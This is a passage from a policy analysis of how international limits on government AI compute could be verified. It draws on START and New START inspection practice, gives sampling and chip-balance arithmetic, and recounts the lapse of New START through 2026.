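Three hundred checks work about as well on 100,000 chips as on 4,000, so checking would take the least effort per chip at the largest data centers. At the intelligence agency, 300 randomly chosen chips would sit on about 230 of its 500 boards. If each of those boards stopped for an hour, the agency would lose the equivalent of about half an hour of work across the whole site. The loss would be greater if all 4,000 chips were being used for a single training run, because the run would have to pause until the inspectors finished.

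By this measure New START's sample was small, since each side opened at most ten missiles a year. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65 percent chance of catching it. With extra warheads on one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been less than 10 percent. Inspections served mainly to make cheating risky, and satellites and notices provided the rest of the verification. Inspectors can query chips electronically, so a single visit to a data center could test far more items than New START's inspectors opened in a decade.

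The arithmetic depends on the inspectors choosing freely. If the agency could withhold 5 percent of its racks as too sensitive, it would put all the false entries there, and no number of checks on the rest would find them. The team leader should draw the sample with dice or a random number generator after the agency has handed over its list, since people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns. The inspectors should pick individual chips from across the hall, because an owner might fake whole racks. If 1 percent of the intelligence agency's entries were false, they would cover 40 chips, little more than one rack. A team that checked ten complete racks, or 320 chips, would have only about an 8 percent chance of including the one fake rack.

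A check may also miss a false entry, perhaps because the owner has extracted some chips' keys. If this happens half the time, the share *f* is in effect halved, and 300 checks have about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one false entry when 1 percent of entries are false.

Honest owners will also fail some checks. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, as estimated earlier, and a dead chip stays in its rack for two weeks, a random sample of 300 chips would include about one dead chip. One unresponsive chip therefore would not prove that a declaration was false. Inspectors would look it up in the repair log and check it again on the next visit.

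Inspectors are limited more by the number of sites than by the number of chips. Suppose a government declares 250,000 chips and 10,000 of the entries are false. If inspectors could sample at random from the whole list, 57 checks would give them a 90 percent chance of finding a false entry. But they can check only the sites they visit, and the government may have put all the false entries at one site. If there are 34 sites and inspectors visit 18 different ones each year, they have a 53 percent chance of reaching that site in a given year. Over two years, their chance of finding a false entry is about 75 percent, allowing for a 5 percent chance of missing the false entries when they visit the site.

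Inspectors can improve on this by making more visits and checking fewer chips at each. False entries concentrated at one site make up a large share of that site's list, and if 10 percent of the list is false, 30 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. A team that split 300 checks among ten sites would usually do better than one that made them all at one site.

Baker uses nearly the same formula to estimate the work of checking AI chips everywhere, including private ones. The estimate assumes 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far more than exist, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Finding it with 90 percent probability would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines roughly 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. A declaration limited to government compute would take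 far fewer checks.

These checks test only the entries on the list. Finding chips that the owner never listed takes other methods.

### What the chips are doing

Even with a perfect count of chips, a rival would have to guess how they were being used. Running at half their top speed with 16-bit numbers, the intelligence agency's 4,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about six days. An inspector who arrived the following week would find the same 125 racks whether the chips had spent those days training a model or translating documents. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model here, since its inspectors never had to work out what a computer was being used for.

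START came nearest with telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, such as its acceleration, how long its engines burn, and each manoeuvre to release a warhead. With few exceptions, START banned encryption, jamming, narrow beams that only the owner could pick up, and capsules that recorded the data for the owner to collect later. The two sides also exchanged tapes and the information needed to read them. From this data, each side could estimate how much the other's missiles could lift and how many warheads they might carry, both of which START limited.

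Russia resisted the same rule in New START. It was testing new missiles while the United States occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. The two governments began to settle the dispute in January 2010, when two senior American officials flew to Moscow. The governments agreed to drop the general ban on encryption and to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. New START no longer limited how much weight missiles could lift, and its inspectors counted the warheads actually on board. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need the telemetry to check compliance. Baker, citing the chief US negotiator, says some senators had insisted on telemetry because it had been so central to START.

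Inspectors could also ask the agency to run an agreed program on a few boards and time it, to confirm that the chips are as fast as declared. Like telemetry from a missile's test flight, the result would show what the equipment can do without revealing its everyday use. Baker suggests going further, with chips that log their own activity in a way the owner cannot alter unnoticed. Russia's objection would also apply to these logs, because the government with the more advanced AI work would reveal more through them and so have less reason to agree.

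Recent proposals differ on how to check chip use. The MIRI draft limits training, which requires checking what chips are doing, at first through inspectors with continuing access to them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, the other Uppsala analysis of 2026, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes starting with remote monitoring. A new international body would continuously watch power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use, and any measurements operators volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and go elsewhere when something looked wrong or a member state asked.

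Their evidence comes from 99 compliance measures in 33 treaties. International bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This shows what such bodies have preferred, but it is little evidence of whether remote monitoring would reveal how a military cluster is used. A classified cluster does not sell cloud services, and its power use shows at most that it is busy. Both Uppsala analyses came out of a two-day workshop, and neither involved tests on real chips. Wan and colleagues expect less from checks on use. They think reporting duties and agreed triggers for closer checks would transfer to AI more easily than access to the systems themselves.

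Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to a shortage of qualified people. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspector who could tell a weapons simulation from a language model on a running cluster would be hard to hire and even harder to keep. Inspectors can learn to read rack numbers and test signatures in a few weeks, which is a practical reason to begin with a count.

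## Looking for stocks that were never declared

Inspectors could confirm every chip on a government's list without learning whether the list was complete. The United States and the Soviet Union looked for undeclared missiles mainly with satellites, and START included rules that made the satellites more useful. The treaty also allowed visits to a few places where hidden assembly seemed possible, and put permanent monitors at the gates of missile factories. All of these methods would be harder to apply to chips.

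### Rules that helped the satellites

According to the Congressional Research Service, START and New START had nearly identical articles on satellites and other remote collection. The articles banned both interference with this collection and concealment from it. The concealment ban covered test ranges, where a party might otherwise hide a missile or its launcher, but not ordinary cover and concealment at missile bases or shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

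START made up for these exceptions with open-air displays, which the US State Department's text of the treaty describes. Each side could ask seven times a year to see some of the other's road-mobile launchers, its missile trains, or the bombers at one air base. The owner had 12 hours to bring the weapons outside, or to move the launchers halfway out of their garages and open the roofs. The weapons stayed in view until 18 hours after the request.

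START also limited where each side could keep its weapons. Apart from missiles in transit, spare missiles could be only at ten kinds of site, such as factories, repair plants and test ranges. The garages at a mobile missile site could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. Neither side could have underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. A satellite picture of a missile in the wrong place was therefore evidence of a violation, whatever the owner said the missile was for.

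A picture of an unlisted data center would prove much less, because most data centers belong to companies. An agreement could require governments to keep their chips only at listed sites, but to prove a violation, the other side would have to show that the chips in an unlisted building were the government's.

The rule against concealment would need rewriting too. Every data center has a roof, so an exception for shelters would cover all of them. A more useful rule would ban efforts to disguise a site's power supply or waste heat. Open-air displays have no good counterpart for chips. An owner could agree to shut down its declared chips for an hour so that heat sensors could detect anything still running, but with 12 hours' warning it would shut down the undeclared chips as well.

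### How much of a data center shows from outside

At the earlier figure of 20 kilowatts for 16 H100s, each chip and its share of the server need about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling. The table lists the resulting loads with Scher and colleagues' estimates, cited earlier, of how easily a rival could find sites of each size.

| H100s at one site | Power for the servers | Chance of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues |
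|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | Probably easy to find |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | Unsure |
| Fewer than 100 | Less than 0.125 megawatts | May be quite difficult |

A 12.5-megawatt site usually needs a substation and rows of cooling units, which satellites can photograph, and its heat may show in infrared images. A 1.25-megawatt site could run on the existing supply of a factory or large office building, and its cooling units would look ordinary.

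The estimates are expert judgments, not results of tests against a government trying to hide something. They also depend on the type of chip. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, but has the computing power of about two and a half H100s. A government could therefore reach 10,000 H100-equivalents with 4,000 B200s and about 7 megawatts, if the power used by the rest of each server grew in proportion. Each new generation of chips gives an owner more computing power for the same electrical load.

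Other researchers are less confident in satellites. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through the supply chain, partly because covert data centers may be hard to detect. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) class satellite images and open-source information as supplements that are less robust than their main methods. Daley (2026) is more hopeful in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination. But he says governments could compel data centers to produce records "once identified", which leaves open how to identify a hidden one.

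Recent attempts to count chips from public evidence also suggest caution. The study of large clusters by Pilz and colleagues missed most of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled to China was more than five times its lowest. Neither group had spy satellites, and many of the missing clusters were probably visible but poorly documented. Still, the wide range of the smuggling estimate suggests that pictures of buildings are not enough to count the chips inside.

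### Buried, scattered and shared chips

Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the site still needs power lines or generators and a way to release heat. An owner could release the heat into a river or share a tunnel complex with other equipment, so a satellite might reveal a busy underground site without showing what was in it. START could ban underground submarine facilities because the two sides were willing to do without them. A ban on underground data centers would be harder to negotiate, since armed forces bury command posts to protect them from attack. Requiring each side to declare underground sites above an agreed power level would be more realistic.

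Scattering chips is a better way to hide them. The hundred clusters of just under 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would each draw only about 1.25 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let sites of about 5,000 chips work together on one large training run. Other work would not require linking the sites, because separate clusters can run copies of the same finished model for intelligence analysis or cyber operations.

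The simplest way to hide military compute may be to use a site that everyone already knows about. Suppose a commercial data center has 50 megawatts of server power and a defence ministry secretly uses a tenth of it. That tenth could power 4,000 H100s, and nothing outside the building would change. Daley distinguishes the problem of detecting a clandestine cluster from the problem of accounting for and attributing a training run divided among companies or countries. Government chips in a shared building are also an accounting problem. The evidence is in contracts and access records, so better satellites would not help.

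### Getting into a suspected site

START allowed "suspect-site inspections", but only to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors could visit only facilities on an agreed list, and each visit counted toward the yearly quota of 15 inspections for checking updated data. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the list at three sites for each side. New START had no such list.

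To pursue a suspicion about anywhere else, a government had to go through START's consultative commission. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, it could call a special session and propose a "visit with special right of access" to the suspected site. The other side had seven days to reply. It could accept the visit, suggest another way to settle the concern, or postpone the session by up to ten days. The session could last 30 days. A government that asked for a session one week ahead could therefore wait 47 days for it to end and still not get a visit.

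That delay was tolerable for a missile factory, which would still be there afterward. But 1,000 H100s fit in 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes in total, which a crew could truck away overnight. A compute agreement would need a right to visit a suspected site within hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes such "challenge inspections" as one of its ways of finding chips.

A government could still refuse a challenge visit. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. This would put pressure on a government hiding chips, but it would put the same pressure on one hiding something else, such as a codebreaking center. The requesting side's choice of building would also hint at what its satellites or agents had seen. Either government would probably accept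 at most two or three of these visits a year.

### The gate at Votkinsk

A more systematic way to find undeclared missiles was to count them as they were made. Before START, the United States estimated Soviet missile production from satellite pictures, but the satellites could not watch a factory all the time, and analysts had trouble telling which vehicles leaving it carried missiles. START therefore let each side station monitors permanently at the other's plants that assembled mobile missiles.

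Under the INF Treaty, American monitors were stationed at the plant in Votkinsk, Russia, from 1988, while Soviet monitors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. That arrangement ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that carries out American treaty inspections. START gave the United States a separate right to monitor Votkinsk, which continued after the INF right ended. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* names two other plants open to monitoring, at Pavlograd in Ukraine and Promontory in Utah. The Promontory plant made the first stage of the American Peacekeeper missile. The United States deployed the Peacekeeper only in silos, but classed it as mobile so that Moscow would not be the only side with foreign monitors at its plants.

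The inspecting side could have the whole plant fenced, with a single gate for every vehicle large enough to carry a first stage. The gate had scales and measuring devices, and the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* also lists television cameras. Each side could have up to 300 approved monitors. The host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject an inspector only on narrow grounds. The negotiators worried more about spying by monitors, who would stay longer and move around more freely.

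By 2009 only the United States still had monitors at the other country's missile plant. Russia had withdrawn its monitors from Utah years earlier, after the United States stopped making Peacekeeper motors. In November 2008 the Bush administration proposed a successor treaty without monitoring at Votkinsk, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Union of Concerned Scientists says Russia then turned down American efforts to restore it in New START. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before each missile left the plant, which gave the United States time to point its satellites at the gate.

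The Heritage Foundation criticized New START's checks as "Potemkin Village Verification", meaning that they looked impressive but verified little. Critics objected to the loss of an independent count. They also objected that New START had dropped the notices and inspections linked to field exercises, so Russia might sneak extra missiles into a base when its launchers returned.

Defenders replied that the danger had passed. Linton Brooks, who negotiated START for the United States, said the concern about large numbers of spare missiles had "proven not to be a genuine worry." Any missiles Moscow had hidden before START would by then be old and probably poorly maintained. One American inspector described the work at Votkinsk as monotonous, with months between missiles. The defenders' case was reasonable, but it rested on facts about Russian missiles in 2010, so it does not show that advance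 notice can replace monitors in general.

### Chip factories as the gate

Chip factories are the closest counterpart to Votkinsk because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that this supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that chips are closer than buildings to what an agreement would regulate. A monitor who counted chips as they left the factory would not need to know where every data center was.

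Without monitors, a rival can estimate a factory's output in much the same way as American analysts once estimated Soviet missile production. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and not every chip works:

chips made = wafers processed × chips per wafer × share that work

Suppose a plant processes 5,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and half of the chips work. It makes 150,000 working chips a month. If the rival knows the wafer and chip counts, but knows only that between 40 and 60 percent of the chips work, its estimate runs from 120,000 to 180,000, an error of up to 20 percent either way.

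The comparison with Votkinsk fails in several ways. Votkinsk belonged to one of the treaty's parties and made missiles only for that party. Most of the best American-designed chips come from factories in Taiwan that serve customers worldwide. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory, would not be a party to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centers, so some chips are never sold in the ordinary way. China also makes its own chips. Washington would most want monitors at the Chinese plants, but Beijing would be reluctant to admit them because their counts would show how well China was coping with American export controls.

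A size test at the gate would not work either, because a van can carry thousands of chips. Monitors would have to count the chips on the production line or seal the boxes, which would take them much further into the plant than the American monitors needed to go at Votkinsk. New START's cheaper alternative, which gives 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves the factory so that satellites can watch for it, would also fail because a pallet of chips looks like any other pallet.

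Monitors at factory gates would also arrive too late to count the chips already sold. The United States had the same problem with mobile missiles the Soviet Union built before START. The problem shrank as the missiles aged, and it should shrink faster with chips. A government that hid 100,000 H100s in 2023 would have the equivalent of 40,000 newer Blackwell chips. It would need regular deliveries of new chips to keep up, and each delivery would be another chance to detect the stock. But old chips still run useful models, so a hidden stock might matter for years.

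### A balance of chips

Production figures are most useful when analysts combine them with trade figures and declarations. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and plutonium, and call what is left over "material unaccounted for". For chips, the sum would be

unexplained remainder = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

The next table works through the calculation for an invented Country C, where both companies and the government have declared their chips. Smuggled chips count as a separate kind of import. Each error is a range that should contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time.

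| Item | H100-equivalents | Error, plus or minus |
|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Imported legally | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| Smuggled in | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Exported | −100,000 | 10,000 |
| Destroyed or failed | −150,000 | 40,000 |
| Declared by the government | −200,000 | 2,000 |
| Declared by companies | −1,250,000 | 60,000 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **100,000** | **206,000** |

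Errors that are independent of one another partly cancel out, so the total error is smaller than their sum. It is the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(120² + 20² + 150² + 10² + 40² + 2² + 60²) ≈ 206 thousand

The true remainder could be anywhere from zero to about 306,000. Country C may have a hidden stock several times the size of El Capitan, or the rival may have overestimated the smuggling, so the rival could not fairly accuse Country C on this evidence.

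Suppose the rival's government decides that 50,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be militarily useful. If it raises an alarm only when the remainder exceeds the error, a hidden stock of that size would usually go unnoticed. A stock of 206,000 would set off the alarm about half the time, and a stock of about 380,000 would do so 95 percent of the time.

The total error is about 11 percent of the 1.8 million chips that Country C has made or acquired. At that rate, the error reaches 50,000 chips once a country has made or acquired about 440,000. With an error of 5 percent, it would reach 50,000 at a million. The method therefore suits countries with few chips and becomes less useful as the stock grows, whereas a rival would want it to become more useful.

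Even with better information, the total error would remain large. Monitors at Country C's factories might cut the error on home production from 120,000 to 10,000, but the total error would fall only to about 168,000 because smuggling would remain uncertain. If investigators also halved the error on smuggling, the total would still be about 107,000. Epoch AI's range for real smuggling to China is far wider than the one in the table.

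If a declaration covered only government chips, the rival would have to estimate the companies' 1.25 million chips from outside. An error of 15 percent on that figure would raise the total error to about 272,000 chips. Each government could instead collect reports from its companies, as President Biden's revoked order did for large clusters, and give the other side only the national total. The other side would still have to check that total, since a government could hide its own chips in the companies' figure.

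The choice of 50,000 as the threshold matters as much as the arithmetic. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, but chips have no such natural threshold. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations, because tolerating them was politically damaging, but the Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards were quite similar in practice.

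Daley expects political fights over any threshold for compute. In the 1963 dispute over on-site inspections for a nuclear test ban, Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number was a technical finding. Opponents of a compute agreement could likewise choose a very low threshold, point out that the balance could not detect so small an amount, and call the agreement unverifiable.

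### Six layers of verification

Because satellites, factory counts and balances all leave gaps, Baker and colleagues propose several independent methods. These are meant for verifying rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, a wider task than checking a list of government chips. Verifiers must confirm that declared work is what the owner claims and that no significant work is undeclared. Undeclared work includes both unreported use of known data centers and any use of chips that the owner has hidden altogether.

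Baker and colleagues' scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone if governments built it fully. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works, except for national intelligence, which they say may be feasible without the other side's agreement.

| Layer | How it would work | Does the inspected government have to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Yes, and it may have to replace insecure chips |
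| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Yes |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure the chips' total work, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations through a private channel | Yes for an official program, no for a defector |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes |
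| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | No |

The first three would be the most precise, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. A more basic problem for finding hidden stocks is that a tap or sensor at a declared site measures nothing at an undiscovered one. Features built into every chip at the factory could help find hidden chips, but only if those chips had to send data to an outside party, and a government that wanted to hide chips would keep them off any outside network.

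The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say this would depend on how many people knew of a violation, how loyal they were and how well they could lie. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips needs technicians, electricians and suppliers, some of whom might talk. An intelligence agency could make that less likely by choosing people it had already vetted and telling most of them that the site had been declared.

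The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on people. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies in each member country would search for chips together, using company reports, power data and whistleblowers. This could work well against a private company breaking its own country's law, but it would work badly against the state itself, because police are unlikely to raid their own army. To find undeclared government chips, a rival would depend mostly on its own spies and satellites, as the United States did before START, plus any challenge inspections it had negotiated.

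## How the New START exchange stopped, 2020 to 2026

New START inspections ended in 2020, and the treaty's consultative commission last met in 2021. The exchange of notices and data stopped in 2023. Russia stopped updating its list of missiles early that year, so the United States had to rely on its own spies and satellites even for the missiles that Russia had declared. The limits lapsed with the treaty on 5 February 2026.

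### The pandemic pause and the extension

In March 2020 both governments halted inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia had last announced a visit by its inspectors on 25 February, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The two sides kept exchanging data every six months, and notices continued at nearly the same rate as before.

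The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). Russia refused. Within two weeks of taking office in January 2021, President Biden agreed with President Putin to extend it for the full five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) notes that the treaty did not allow a further extension, so both governments knew it would end in February 2026.

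The extension did not restart inspections. The consultative commission held its last session in October 2021, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Russia closes its sites

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The State Department says it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June and repeatedly told Moscow so, but Russia sent none. In August Russia refused an American inspection, complaining of problems with reciprocal access to American sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. It also cited American support for Ukraine and Western sanctions.

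The two sides scheduled a session of the consultative commission in Cairo for late November and expected to discuss the inspections there. Russia postponed it the day before, attributing the decision to "the political level". The treaty's protocol required a session within 45 days of the requested date. Russia let the deadline pass and would not set a new date, now openly objecting to American statements and actions over the war.

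Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, argued publicly that arms control "cannot be isolated from geopolitical realities". He also said progress was impossible until the United States reconsidered its policy of "inflicting strategic defeat on Russia", as quoted in USC Dornsife's *Russia is violating the last remaining nuclear treaty with the US*. In late January 2023, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov warned that New START "may well fall victim" to the dispute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*.

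On 31 January the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, citing Russia's refusal to allow inspections or meet in the treaty's commission. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia accused Washington of politicizing arms control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats the finding as a turning point because both governments had until then still expressed commitment to the treaty's limits.

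### The suspension

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia gave the United States formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said that Russia would not resume participation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. He later clarified that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. The commission could not have settled either condition, since the treaty did not cover military support for Ukraine, and France and Britain were not parties to it.

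Under general treaty law, a state may suspend a treaty if the other party has committed a serious, or "material", breach, and Russia alleged that the United States had done so. The U.S. State Department (2024) said that the United States had not breached the treaty, "materially or otherwise", and that the suspension was therefore legally invalid, as it had told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023. VOA reported that Western experts also found no provision in the treaty for such a suspension. In the American view, Russia was still bound by every obligation, and each missed notice or update was a further violation.

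Behind the legal dispute, the two governments disagreed about whether nuclear arms control could be kept separate from the rest of their relations. Ryabkov called the American approach "compartmentalization". In 2023 he told the news agency TASS that Washington was picking out the issues that interested it and setting aside others that were just as important to Russia. The Biden administration held that the war did not excuse Russia from the treaty, and that the suspension would not reduce American support for Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

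The United States wanted inspections and data, and Russia could withhold them without deploying any more warheads. But Russia also lost information about American forces when the exchange stopped. It evidently thought the pressure on Washington, or the protest, was worth the loss.

China has also tied arms control to other disputes. In 2024 it suspended strategic stability talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A compute exchange between the two countries could be halted for similar reasons.

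### What the United States withheld in return

In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, and Russia promptly rejected it. Washington then withheld its own half of the exchange in two steps, on 30 March and 1 June:

- **Data.** Once it had confirmed that Russia would not send the update due on 30 March, the United States did not send its own.
- **Notifications.** From 1 June it stopped reporting changes in the status and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers.
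- **Inspections.** It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending applications, and cancelled the standing clearance for Russian inspection aircraft.
- **Telemetry.** It stopped providing measurements from its missile tests. The two sides had to agree in the commission each year on how many launches to cover, and Russia would not meet.

The United States called these steps "countermeasures". International law lets a state withhold something it owes to bring the other side back into compliance, if it gives notice and the step is proportionate and reversible. The State Department said its steps met those tests and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. None of the steps suspended the treaty's limits on strategic weapons.

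Russia stopped sending notifications on 28 February but received American ones for another three months. If the United States sent half of the usual 2,000 or so notifications a year, Russia received roughly 250 in that time.

On 15 May 2023 the United States also published its totals as of 1 March, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, the State Department's January 2024 report listed 1,419 deployed American warheads, 131 below the limit.

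### What Washington could still tell about Russian warheads

The State Department continued to report to Congress on Russian compliance. The table lists its main findings on deployed warheads. The sources are Air & Space Forces Magazine for 2022, Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* for mid-2023, the Arms Control Association for all of 2023, and the department's own report for 2024.

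| Period | Finding on the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Russia was likely under the limit at the end of the year, and any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
| To 1 July 2023 | Russia had not engaged in significant activity above the treaty's limits |
| 2023 | Russia likely did not exceed the limit |
| 2024 | Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times |

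The finding for 2022, when data and notices were still arriving, already allowed for a small excess over the limit, and the finding for 2023 was more reassuring. But in mid-2023 the department warned that its confidence would "diminish over time" without verification, and it was less confident in its finding for 2024.

The U.S. State Department found that in 2024 Russia violated the treaty's provisions on inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and telemetry. It could not determine whether Russia had complied with the warhead limit throughout the year, and called this a "serious compliance concern". The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone above the limits on a large scale, and judged that the violations did not threaten American national security. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits, but declined to discuss the American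 concern or provide information that might ease it.

Warheads were the hardest to count because satellites cannot see them. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (December 2023) judged that both sides could probably still count each other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would grow less sure about warheads. Without updates and inspections, Washington had no declared warhead total to start from and no figures for individual missiles to check.

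The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, a total of about 40 percent of the treaty limit. American intelligence could apparently rule out an increase on that scale, but not one of a few dozen warheads or fewer. The federation points out that the finding that Russia may have exceeded the limit came from national technical means, not from inspections, which counts in favor of satellites and other sensors. Even so, "may have exceeded" is a weak finding to present to another government, and Russia no longer recognized any obligation to respond. The State Department conceded that a resumed exchange would not have removed all the uncertainty either.

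The Senate's conditions for ratifying the treaty required a report by 31 January each year. The department does not appear to have published one covering 2025, which would have been due five days before the treaty expired.

### The Russian offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for one year after it expired. The offer did not include verification. President Trump said in October that it sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", and that he would get a better agreement, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

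Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team for New START, told a Senate committee on 3 February that Russia could quickly get ahead in loading extra warheads if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its own force. Critics quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) saw no use in limits without verification, and some were already calling New START a "zombie" treaty. The limits had already gone without inspections for almost six years and without data for three, so the offer would have prolonged the existing arrangement. It would also have kept a number against which each side could roughly judge the other's forces.

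The Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February that it had received no formal reply, and the treaty lapsed the next day. The two sides had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding during talks in Abu Dhabi (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

Trump wrote on 5 February that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the American reasons in Geneva the next day. New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which Russia has many more of than the United States, and had not limited China's growing arsenal. He also mentioned the reserve warheads that the United States could deploy if the president ordered it. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that Beijing would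 not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and urged Washington to accept the Russian proposal.

### Since February 2026

Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia was still keeping to the limits and would continue only as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, was unaware of any "gentlemen's agreement" to keep them, according to the news report *State Department Official*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that the administration called instead for talks that included both Russia and China.

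Both countries could add warheads, though at very different speeds. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks but would need many months to add warheads across its submarine fleet. Congress had already provided $62 million in 2025 to reopen submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to meet the treaty's limits. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favors a modest increase because China's expansion gives American planners more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, doubts that this would help, since Russia and China could increase their forces too.

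Without data, either side may plan for the worst. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, expects intelligence estimates to widen from narrow figures to ranges, and commanders to ask for more weapons as a result. He also worries that practical knowledge will be lost, because experienced inspectors and negotiators are no longer training their successors.

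The two governments blamed each other over the summer. On 25 July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its capacity for a rapid nuclear build-up (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, from the state-run outlet Sputnik, 2026). On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, a source in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that the two countries were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

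By the autumn the Kremlin was pressing for talks. On 28 September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" because the subject needs long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 20 October he called the lack of any treaty framework "extremely dangerous", but repeated that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. In March, President Emmanuel Macron had said that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size.

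The Shenzhen summit of 19 November did not restart the exchange. Trump, Xi and Putin pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Kang reported that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers.

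### Which parts lasted

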